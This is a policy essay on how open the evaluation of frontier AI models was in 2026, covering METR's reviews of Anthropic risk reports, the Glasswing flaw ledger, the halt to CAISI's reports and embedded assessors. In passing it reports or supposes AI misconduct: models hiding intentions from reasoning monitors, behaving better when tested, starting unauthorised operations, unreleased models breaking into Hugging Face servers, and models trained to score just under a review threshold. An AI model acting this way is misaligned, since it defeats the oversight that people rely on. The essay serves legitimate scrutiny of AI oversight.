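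The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the two figures are hard to compare. According to Stanford HAI, 2025 was the first year the index changed its indicators. The list of companies also changed, and the researchers had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI. Companies that prepared their own submissions scored considerably higher. Meta's fall from 60 to 31 is probably too large for the new indicators alone to explain, but Anthropic's five-point loss could easily be an effect of the method. Cases where a company stopped disclosing something are better evidence of a decline. For instance, AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

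Most of the index covers other matters, such as training data, energy and how customers use the models. On safety tests, it found that companies usually published results but seldom gave enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used, so readers can't rule out that the models had memorised answers.

Readers also have to rely heavily on the companies' own testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them. Of the 519 evaluations it could trace, 68 percent were internal, and developers had funded some of the outside evaluators.

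### Corrections to Anthropic's sabotage reports

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on "sabotage risk", the danger that a model acting on its own could contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by corrupting safety research or the training data of future models. The company concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR spent about ten weeks reviewing drafts, including an unredacted version, and published its assessment alongside the report.

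METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how an outside reviewer's questions led Anthropic to correct a safety claim. Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and monitors read this text for signs of bad intentions. If training pushes the model to make its reasoning look good, it may learn to leave the bad intentions out. METR asked Anthropic how much pressure of this kind it had applied. Anthropic first said it was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

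An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor, mostly because Anthropic had revised its report, though a few of the remaining issues are new. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but still thought Anthropic was too confident that Opus 4 could not recognise a test and behave better during it.

This is good evidence that outside review catches mistakes, but weaker evidence for publication. METR made its most important correction before the report came out, using answers that Anthropic gave it in confidence and it still cannot publish. Readers of the final version would never have seen the original claim about training pressure.

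Publication also helped readers see which part of the conclusion they had to take on trust. METR confirmed in its public review that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred and given fair reasons for the redactions. It found that the only redactions material to its own assessment concerned how much computation Anthropic had used and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4.

Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication and made no changes. METR later secured more independence for its industry-wide assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which states that the participating companies had no right to approve it.

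METR (2026) conducted a similar review for Claude Opus 4.6. It received a sabotage report with five passages that the public version leaves out, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR reviewed the 11 February version and then a 3 March revision, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match. It again agreed that the risk was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

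In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research and again expected changes to the public text. Anthropic was evidently willing to revise a report after criticism. But without METR's account of the changes, anyone who read only the first version would have missed them.

### The ledger of software flaws

Anthropic has also published a long record of software flaws, which outsiders can check without its help. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic itself had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. It tracks these findings on a public dashboard, with a ledger that lists individual flaws and whether the software's maintainers have fixed them.

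The ledger supports a claim about a dangerous ability. Anthropic announced at launch that Mythos had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, and the same skill would be useful to an attacker. The ledger is not strictly an evaluation, because Mythos was looking for unknown flaws in real software, with no answer key.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compared that claim with the ledger as of 2 November. VulnCheck, a security company that sells information about software flaws, counted 37,966 findings on the dashboard, of which the ledger listed 7,349.

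| Status on 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, with no fix recorded | 4,866 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Found but not listed in the ledger | 30,617 |

The 217 fixes are 0.6 percent of everything Anthropic had found and about 4 percent of the 5,083 flaws it had reported to maintainers, excluding withdrawn reports and duplicates. The first figure is a fair measure of how much work remains, but the second is a fairer measure of the maintainers' work because it counts only flaws reported to them. Neither is strong evidence about whether the flaws are real, since a maintainer can take months to fix a genuine one.

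Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) mixed up two of these totals. It described the 4,866 reported flaws as almost 13 percent of the 5,276 that remain after removing duplicates and withdrawals. They are 92 percent of that total and 13 percent of all 37,966. The error is small, but it shows that critics also make mistakes with published data. Readers can correct this one because the counts are public.

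VulnCheck's most important result came from an earlier check in September, which compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). If the same gap held across all the findings, the number of high-severity flaws would fall by more than 40 percent. Anthropic had already acknowledged that Claude rated flaws as more severe than outside assessors did, but the ledger let other people measure the difference.

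They could not explain it. The ledger leaves out the separate measurements behind each rating, such as how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw. Garrity (2026) had complained about this in June in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. The same month, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) made a broader complaint in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, where he found something "fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic would not release the details needed to understand it. The danger of exposing unfixed flaws is no reason to withhold severity measurements for flaws that maintainers have already patched and announced.

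Other discrepancies may be less serious. In September the dashboard listed 421 flaws as patched, while the ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Anthropic defines the dashboard figure as the number of reported flaws for which maintainers have released fixes, but this definition does not explain the difference. Garrity suspected that an AI system had helped compile the ledger and that nobody had reviewed it properly. But the ledger had received only two bulk updates by then, so it may have been out of date.

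Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's November review against Anthropic's dashboard and concluded that some of the criticism is correct and some relies on an interpretation the figures do not support. The dashboard covers only open-source software. If Microsoft or Cisco uses Mythos to find a flaw in its own product and fixes it quietly, the fix will not appear there, so 217 is a poor estimate of how many flaws the whole project has fixed.

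Anthropic says 94.2 percent of its findings are real. The most direct test came from Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. By early November he had received 45 reports from Anthropic and analysed 34. He found that 19 of those (56 percent) were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. That rejection rate is a good reason to ask which findings the 94.2 percent covers, though one project can't refute an overall rate, especially as Anthropic sends some maintainers reports it has not checked.

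The cases collected here come almost entirely from companies that published more than they had to, so they don't show that Anthropic's records are worse than other companies'. Outsiders can't find errors in results they never see. Suppose two companies each run 100 safety tests and get 10 of them wrong, but one publishes everything and the other publishes nothing. If outsiders find four of the first company's errors and none of the second's, a journalist counting corrections would conclude that the second company does better work.

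### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

Finding a mistake does little good if the company ignores it. Stephen Casper and three colleagues followed up on the findings of outside testers in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center paper published in November 2026. They identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models in 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026.

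They classed 211 of these as bad news about an identifiable model or developer that could be a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. For the 179 that met their criteria for significant risk, they looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a new safeguard, a change to the model or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and linked it to the finding.

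They found no such response for 154 of the 179, or 86 percent. Governments and other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action.

These figures seriously weaken the case that publication alone makes companies behave better. They don't prove that companies ignored 86 percent of the warnings, because a company that fixes a jailbreak quietly, or mentions the fix without naming the tester, counts as not having responded. Companies have some reason to keep quiet, since announcing a fix confirms that the weakness existed. OpenAI publicly described the attack that CAISI found on ChatGPT Agent and credited CAISI, which is the kind of response the researchers were looking for, but this seems to be the exception.

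The other 25 cases also need careful interpretation. A company may credit a tester for a fix it had already planned, or respond because the tester contacted it privately before publishing. Suppose an academic shows that half of Heron's 40 tasks are too easy, and a month later the company replaces them and thanks the academic. Its own engineers might already have been complaining about the same tasks for weeks. The thanks would be sincere, but they would not prove that the tasks would have stayed in use if the company had kept them secret.

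A fairer test would compare how often companies fix similar problems when the findings are published and when they are sent confidentially to the company or a government. The Belfer study could not do this because it covered only published reports. Government institutes that test models privately are well placed to supply the missing data, and would need to release only the number of serious problems they had reported and the number that companies had fixed.

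## What happened when US test reports stopped being public

CAISI had published some of its test results and could have published figures of that kind, but it stopped releasing test reports in June 2026. The months since then are the closest thing so far to a trial of sending results only to the government. Much of the evidence about this period comes from anonymous officials and one side of a lawsuit, so a few details may turn out to be wrong.

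### CAISI's testing up to May 2026

The Biden administration founded what is now CAISI in 2023, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reorganised and renamed it in June 2025, according to a hearing paper from the House Science Committee (2026). It tests American and foreign models. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so this gave it early access to models from five developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

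By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that the public could not yet use. It had published some of its findings, including comparisons of how different models performed, but its agreements with the companies did not require it to, so its superiors could end publication without breaking them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. In at least one case, a company described CAISI's work itself, when OpenAI wrote about the attack on ChatGPT Agent.

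### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. CBS News reported that he had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the federal government to slow innovation. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create a secret test and a voluntary scheme for using it.

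The test is a "classified benchmarking process" that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities. Any model above a threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, sets the threshold and must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency.

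Under the voluntary scheme, a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model it is developing counts as a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

Under the order's text, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, although news reports usually describe them as a period before public release. If Heron's developer joined the scheme, officials might receive the model on 1 March, a group of banks and power companies on 31 March, and the public at some later date. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model before the public does.

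It also rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence. It does not mention CAISI, although the agencies must consult the director of CAISI's parent institute. It neither requires nor forbids publishing results. The only sharing it mentions is with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", which would let officials permit some outside checking.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The order clearly has the director set the standard. It can reasonably be read as also having the director decide which models meet it, but the wording is loose. The sentence giving the director "such a determination" follows a phrase about setting the threshold, and a later clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government"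 whether a particular model qualifies.

If the Federation is right, one official sets the tests, scores them and holds the information needed to check the scores. That would be risky even if the NSA were excellent at the job. Even the five government reviewers in the Heron example could easily have missed a faulty scoring program. The NSA could also benefit from a broad definition, because designating a model can bring early access to a system that is good at finding flaws in other people's software.

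The order covers only cyber capabilities. It gives no reason to keep tests of biological knowledge or deceptive behaviour secret, and CAISI's halt went further than the order.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

Less than two weeks after the signing, administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. This account comes from *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources and reprinted by the Hindustan Times. While finishing the order, White House officials had also made CAISI take down its May announcement of the three new agreements, though a press-release site still carries a copy.

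The administration was divided. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed to give national security more weight in testing, and the order was a victory for them. Some of their colleagues saw the halt as Cairncross's bid for control, and complained that the order had assigned CAISI's existing work to a new group. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's powers and publicly called for it to get more resources. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, worried that too strict a testing process could slow new products, whoever ran it. A White House spokeswoman answered that the entire administration was working closely together.

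On this account, they were mostly fighting over which officials should judge AI models and how strictly. Public access to the results seems to have been a minor issue. This may help explain why publication stopped so easily. Nobody had to repeal a law, hold a hearing or give public notice, and CAISI's agreements with the companies stayed in place.

CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies, so the halt in publication is not evidence that American testing got worse. Testing may have improved, if CAISI's specialists gained more help from agencies with classified knowledge, but outsiders can no longer tell. Developers still publish system cards, and California still requires a summary of their risk assessments, but the public can no longer compare a developer's figures with CAISI's independent ones. If Heron's system card gave a score of 65 percent and CAISI had measured 85,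 only officials and perhaps the company would know about the difference.

The timing made this loss more important. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and suspended both models worldwide, probably because it could not sort its users by nationality that quickly. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) asserts that officials had never before used this export-control power to restrict access to an AI model. The government then let selected trusted partners use Mythos 5 and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

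The restriction may have been justified, but outsiders had no public CAISI assessment of the two models to judge it by. Even a short one issued afterwards would have helped. The government began deciding who could use particular models just as CAISI, its testing body, stopped publishing test reports.

### Seven pages that only some companies have seen

On 3 August a White House official announced that the voluntary framework had been ready by its deadline. The official would not describe its contents and told reporters that their being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day officials presented the framework to Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*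 (Gold, 2026) reported that most smaller and open-source developers were left out of these conversations.

Even the companies in the room had limited access. They had seen a draft and sent back changes, but officials did not let them scan or photograph the version they saw that day, so they are working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September. If a developer and the government remember a clause differently, the developer has no copy to check.

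What outsiders know of the framework comes mainly from leaks to an earlier story, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August:

- A covered frontier model is a closed model, meaning one that people cannot download, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either phrase.
- It leaves out open models, and nothing in it restricts them after release.
- During the government's 30 days, the model sits in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it.
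- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are close to their final form.

Some of this is reassuring. Secure storage and access logs reduce the chance that a dangerous model leaks through the review, a risk the Congressional Research Service also raised. Testing a nearly finished model avoids approving one version and releasing a different one.

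The exclusion of open models should have been debated publicly. Anyone who downloads an open model can try to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back if a problem appears later. The administration may have good reasons for leaving these models out. The best open models are somewhat less capable than the best closed ones, and a rule might push users towards Chinese alternatives. But nobody outside the process could examine the administration's reasons, or even confirm the exclusion, without relying on anonymous sources.

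The framework also lacked a process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. This gap was conspicuous after July, when OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

Secrecy could weaken the scheme, which relies on voluntary participation. Semafor reported industry concerns that companies left out of the briefing would not join because they knew too little about it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who approached it from a security perspective, called the decision "baffling". They want quite different amounts of regulation, but a published text would have helped both make their case.

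### Congress and the information lawsuit

In their letter of 3 August, five Democratic senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff and Mark Warner, gave officials 30 days to explain how they restrict access to advanced models. According to MeriTalk, the senators' main argument was that some customers will choose a Chinese model if they think an American one might disappear overnight without explanation. The senators also wanted Congress to put a testing framework into law.

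That letter was about restrictions and the framework. The Associated Press reported that Congress began asking that same month why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports. In October, two Democratic senators asked about the industry's influence on the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). A letter from individual senators has no legal force. A committee can issue a subpoena, but the majority party usually controls that power.

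On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four federal agencies for records under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government documents. It sued on 1 September. It argued that ordinary delays would make the records useless, because developers release new models every few weeks or months and each release may involve another secret review.

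In mid-September, the White House science office released the first 132 pages, nearly all of them blanked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two senior officials who had taken part in the discussions.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list that came with the refusal.

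| What Protect Democracy asked for | What the government listed | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework's text | A seven-page document dated 31 July | National security; a cybersecurity law; confidential advice within government |
| The identity of the trusted partners | 28 records, nearly all emails to AI developers, dated 25 June to 17 September | National security; the same cybersecurity law; confidential business information |
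| The legal authority for the programme | A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May | Confidential advice within government |
| Terms for companies joining GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws | No record described in those terms | None needed |

These grounds are not equally convincing. The trusted partners' names come from customer lists that developers gave the government in confidence. If the government published one of these lists, a developer might reasonably refuse to provide another. A hostile state would also learn from the names which organisations had the most capable models.

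The national security claim over the framework is harder to accept. That exemption covers only properly classified material, and a White House official implied in August that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified it afterwards, which the rules sometimes permit, or the official may have spoken carelessly. The letter warned of "grave damage to national security" from disclosure, although officials had already shown the framework to a room full of technology companies. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

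The list of withheld records shows that emails about trusted partners began on 25 June, more than a month before the date on the framework. Officials were therefore choosing who could use a powerful model before they had finished the document meant to govern those choices. The Information reported the refusal in November, but the public would not have known about this timing without the list.

The request was refused in full after 12 weeks. A developer that releases a new model every six weeks can put two models through the review in that time.

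Even if Protect Democracy won everything it asked for, the ruling would not make any test results public. The group told the court that it was seeking only the rules and the terms of participation, not the classified benchmarks or the thresholds. The public would still learn how a particular model scored only if the government or the developer chose to publish the result.

Protect Democracy contrasts this with what followed the Hugging Face break-in. On 26 August, about six weeks after the break-in, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis the same day. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet about an attack on another company. Still, the public learned more about the incident from the developer responsible for it than it learned from the government about how models are reviewed.

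### CAISI's leaders and the White House

CAISI also went through several leaders in 2026. In April a former Anthropic researcher became director, but the White House forced the researcher out within days. Some officials thought the real reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, led CAISI during the May agreements and resigned after a few months. CAISI has had no permanent director since, and the head of its parent institute is also its acting director.

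The request that CAISI staff report informally to a White House office became public on 8 November. The Associated Press learned of it from two former government officials and did not identify the office. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI and pointed to its new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The force answers directly to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

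An informal reporting line makes political interference easier to hide. If a White House official formally ordered CAISI to change a finding, an inspector or a congressional committee could later ask for the order, whereas a phone call suggesting that a result "needs more context" might leave no record. In the story, neither former official describes an altered result, and the critics quoted talk about what might happen.

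Others think CAISI would benefit from being closer to the president. It has about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget and, as a small office inside the Commerce Department, can easily lose arguments with the NSA or the Treasury, as it apparently did in June. More influence might be worth some loss of independence if all its work is for government use. The tradeoff is worse for people outside government, who cannot see the evidence and have only the tester's independence as a reason to trust the results.

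The turnover and the departures of other staff could eventually damage CAISI's testing too. There is no public measure yet of whether they have, and CAISI's silence since June makes one hard to create.

### The administration's side

The White House has said little publicly about why it keeps the results secret, so its reasons have to be inferred mainly from the order and the refusal letter. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the American lead in AI. A secret testing period could help with the first two. If Heron can break into hospital networks, it makes sense to let hospitals use it to find their own weaknesses before criminals learn what it can do.

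A secret threshold is also harder to game. Suppose the NSA designates any model that completes at least 60 percent of the agency's test tasks, and developers know both the tasks and the limit. A developer in a hurry could train its model to do badly on a few tasks, so that the model scores 59 percent and avoids the review. This would be much harder if the developer didn't know the tasks or the limit.

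Confidentiality may also persuade companies to cooperate. The government can't compel them to take part under this order, which promises to protect their intellectual property and limit disclosure. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". OpenAI has reason to be polite because the government can restrict its products, so his comment is weak evidence about the quality of the review, but it suggests that at least one leading developer finds the process acceptable.

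These are good arguments for a classified cyber benchmark and for delaying the publication of some results, but they don't justify a halt this broad. CAISI also tests foreign models, and a report on a Chinese model that anyone can download wouldn't reveal any American company's secrets. A short summary of a model's results, published a month after the model's release, wouldn't take away the defenders' head start either.

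The original reason for the halt has also expired. Officials told CAISI to stop publishing while agencies carried out the order, and the 60 days allowed for the order's main testing provisions ended on 1 August. CAISI was still not publishing its research in November. Implementation may have taken longer than planned, or officials may have decided to make the halt permanent, but they have not announced either.

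### UK AISI kept publishing

UK AISI had the same kind of privileged access. Its Zero Energy test used pre-release OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off, which is very close to what the American order treats as classified work. UK AISI still published the scores on 1 December, along with the test's weaknesses.

By then OpenAI had a public version with stricter safeguards, so the British approach combined early access for officials, who could study the results first with the company, with publication soon afterwards for defenders elsewhere. An American hospital could act on the advice that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre drew from the results, even though a foreign government had tested the American product.

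The comparison weakens the argument that companies will cooperate only in secret, since OpenAI worked with UK AISI knowing that it publishes findings. It is less useful for judging whether an American agency could do the same. Britain has not stopped Anthropic or OpenAI from selling a model, and a company may accept publicity more readily from a tester that has never blocked one of its products. UK AISI also chooses what to release, and readers can't tell from Zero Energy alone how many other results the institute has withheld. A future British government could tell UK AISI to stop publishing, much as the White House told CAISI.

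American officials may also be able to limit what the British publish. The White House has reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American authorities test new models first. If the companies agreed, UK AISI would have to publish any findings later, and if American officials never finished testing a model, it might have nothing to publish about that model until it went on sale.

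## Access for selected outside assessors

Now that CAISI has stopped reporting publicly, Americans have few independent checks on what developers say about their own models. One is a published account by vetted outsiders who have read a developer's confidential material. Its value depends on the outsiders' terms of access, which changed considerably during 2026.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR ran the Frontier Risk Report as a pilot between 16 February and 16 March 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. It assessed companies, not particular models, and did not tie its work to any product launch. The exercise could therefore cover internal deployment, where the state laws give the public least. It went roughly like this:

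1. METR sent each company a set of questions about the risk of models acting against their developers' wishes.
2. Each company answered them and gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. The answers covered what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
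4. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and could have others removed or made anonymous.
5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It made minor edits in response, but no company had the right to approve or block the report.

METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small operations without permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

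The companies could decide which facts METR published, but they could not change its conclusions. Under these terms, Heron's developer could have kept the 65 percent score out of the report but could not have made METR call the risk low. Earlier terms were more restrictive. When METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested its downloadable gpt-oss models, OpenAI checked the text first and asked METR to remove a comparison between a draft paper and the published version, because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. The removal did not change METR's conclusions, but the comparison was part of its account of how OpenAI had followed up a METR recommendation, which is the kind of evidence the Belfer researchers struggled to find.

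One weakness of the pilot was that METR had to justify each question in advance. It could ask whether a company's models reasoned in a form that people cannot read, and all four companies said theirs did not. But it could not make open-ended requests, such as asking a company to describe its training process in detail. The staff member who wrote about the project on Planned Obsolescence said that lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR saw them. A friend of the writer compared the process to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner about any doors that might be unlocked, which even an honest owner may not know about.

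A company could also withdraw silently at any point before it approved its first non-public fact. If Heron's developer had joined, read an alarming private report about itself and withdrawn, the public report would have appeared without it, and readers would have had no reason to think anything was missing. The four companies in the report may therefore be a flattering sample of those willing to start. The option to withdraw also gives a company more leverage in any argument over redactions. Still, METR could not compel anyone to take part in an untried process, and some companies might have refused without this option. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a pilot, but not for a regular assessment.

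METR was unusually frank about how needing the companies' goodwill affected its report. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it held back an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Any careful writer would drop such claims, but METR lists these omissions among the effects of its relationships with the companies, so readers can't tell how many it would have made anyway. It also mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting detail was redacted without a note. METR stands by its conclusions, but if these pressures biased the report, they probably made it more favorable to the companies.

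### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR's next big study had better rules about redactions, but also many more redactions. From 12 August to 29 October, it examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using staff interviews and data on training, computing power and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A recent Anthropic system card had given a figure of 1.7 times. METR's estimate was higher because it included unreleased models, which an outsider without special access could not have assessed.

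Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR freely shared its broadest conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A table lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they covered.

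Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In comments quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said the details are commercially sensitive and would also show rivals how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. The second reason is better than an ordinary trade secret claim, because the same details that show the danger would help rivals increase it. But both reasons support the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which one accounts for a given gap.

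The redactions were especially damaging because the evidence was ambiguous. METR reported that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. A second group of experts might well have reached a different answer, whereas with clear evidence they would probably have agreed with METR and added little.

Even so, METR found a difference between the public and private versions of an Anthropic risk report that public readers could not have seen. In the public version, published in August, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading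 indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

Anthropic's public wording was defensible, because the company also thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But most readers would have taken it to mean that the figure was comfortably below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An official with both the public and private versions could have noticed the same thing. If the official had to keep the private version secret, the public would still believe the August wording.

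### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

That study began before the "embedded" programmes, in which outsiders work inside a company for weeks or months. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had privately sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, though Anthropic became more open as talks went on.

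Under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR staff have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or, in general, the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because the evaluators may also work with its competitors. For similar reasons, the six can't share what they learn with other METR researchers, even those working with Anthropic on other projects. This protects secrets but again leaves a few people to interpret the evidence without their colleagues' help.

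On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for bad behaviour in one large training run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests of how its models behave. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish some of what it learns.

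The table compares the pilot with the three embedded arrangements whose publication terms are clearest.

| | Frontier Risk Report | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the assessor? | METR ran the pilot; companies chose whether to join | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member |
| Who can redact? | Each company, for its own non-public facts | Anthropic, within narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can request it for confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
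| Who can delay? | Nobody; companies got a week's notice | No right to delay announced | OpenAI can request a delay | OpenAI can request a delay |
| What do readers learn about redactions? | Only those METR judged highly relevant | METR can object publicly without revealing the content | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions | Transluce can disclose whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

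*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's principles for assessors, one of which is that the company needs time to fix problems before publication. Delay makes sense for a flaw like Heron's firewall trick, but much less for a finding that a company ignored its own threshold, since no attacker can exploit that. If Heron's successor arrives in six weeks, a two-month delay would also mean that customers get the results after they have stopped using the model.

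Transluce accepted a tighter restriction. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce cannot publish results about such models. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee can raise a serious problem with the company's leaders. The state laws already leave these models out of public reports, so the public gets no information about them from either source. Transluce's published results are an incomplete basis for judging OpenAI because they cover only released models.

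Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Suppose an engineer told assessors that Heron's scoring program counted failures as successes. They could inspect the program and publish the error. But if the engineer described a meeting where managers ignored the error, there might be nothing to inspect, and readers would learn only that the company had declined to confirm something. The rule keeps gossip and honest misunderstandings out of a safety report, but it also gives the company a lot of say over the evidence about its own conduct.

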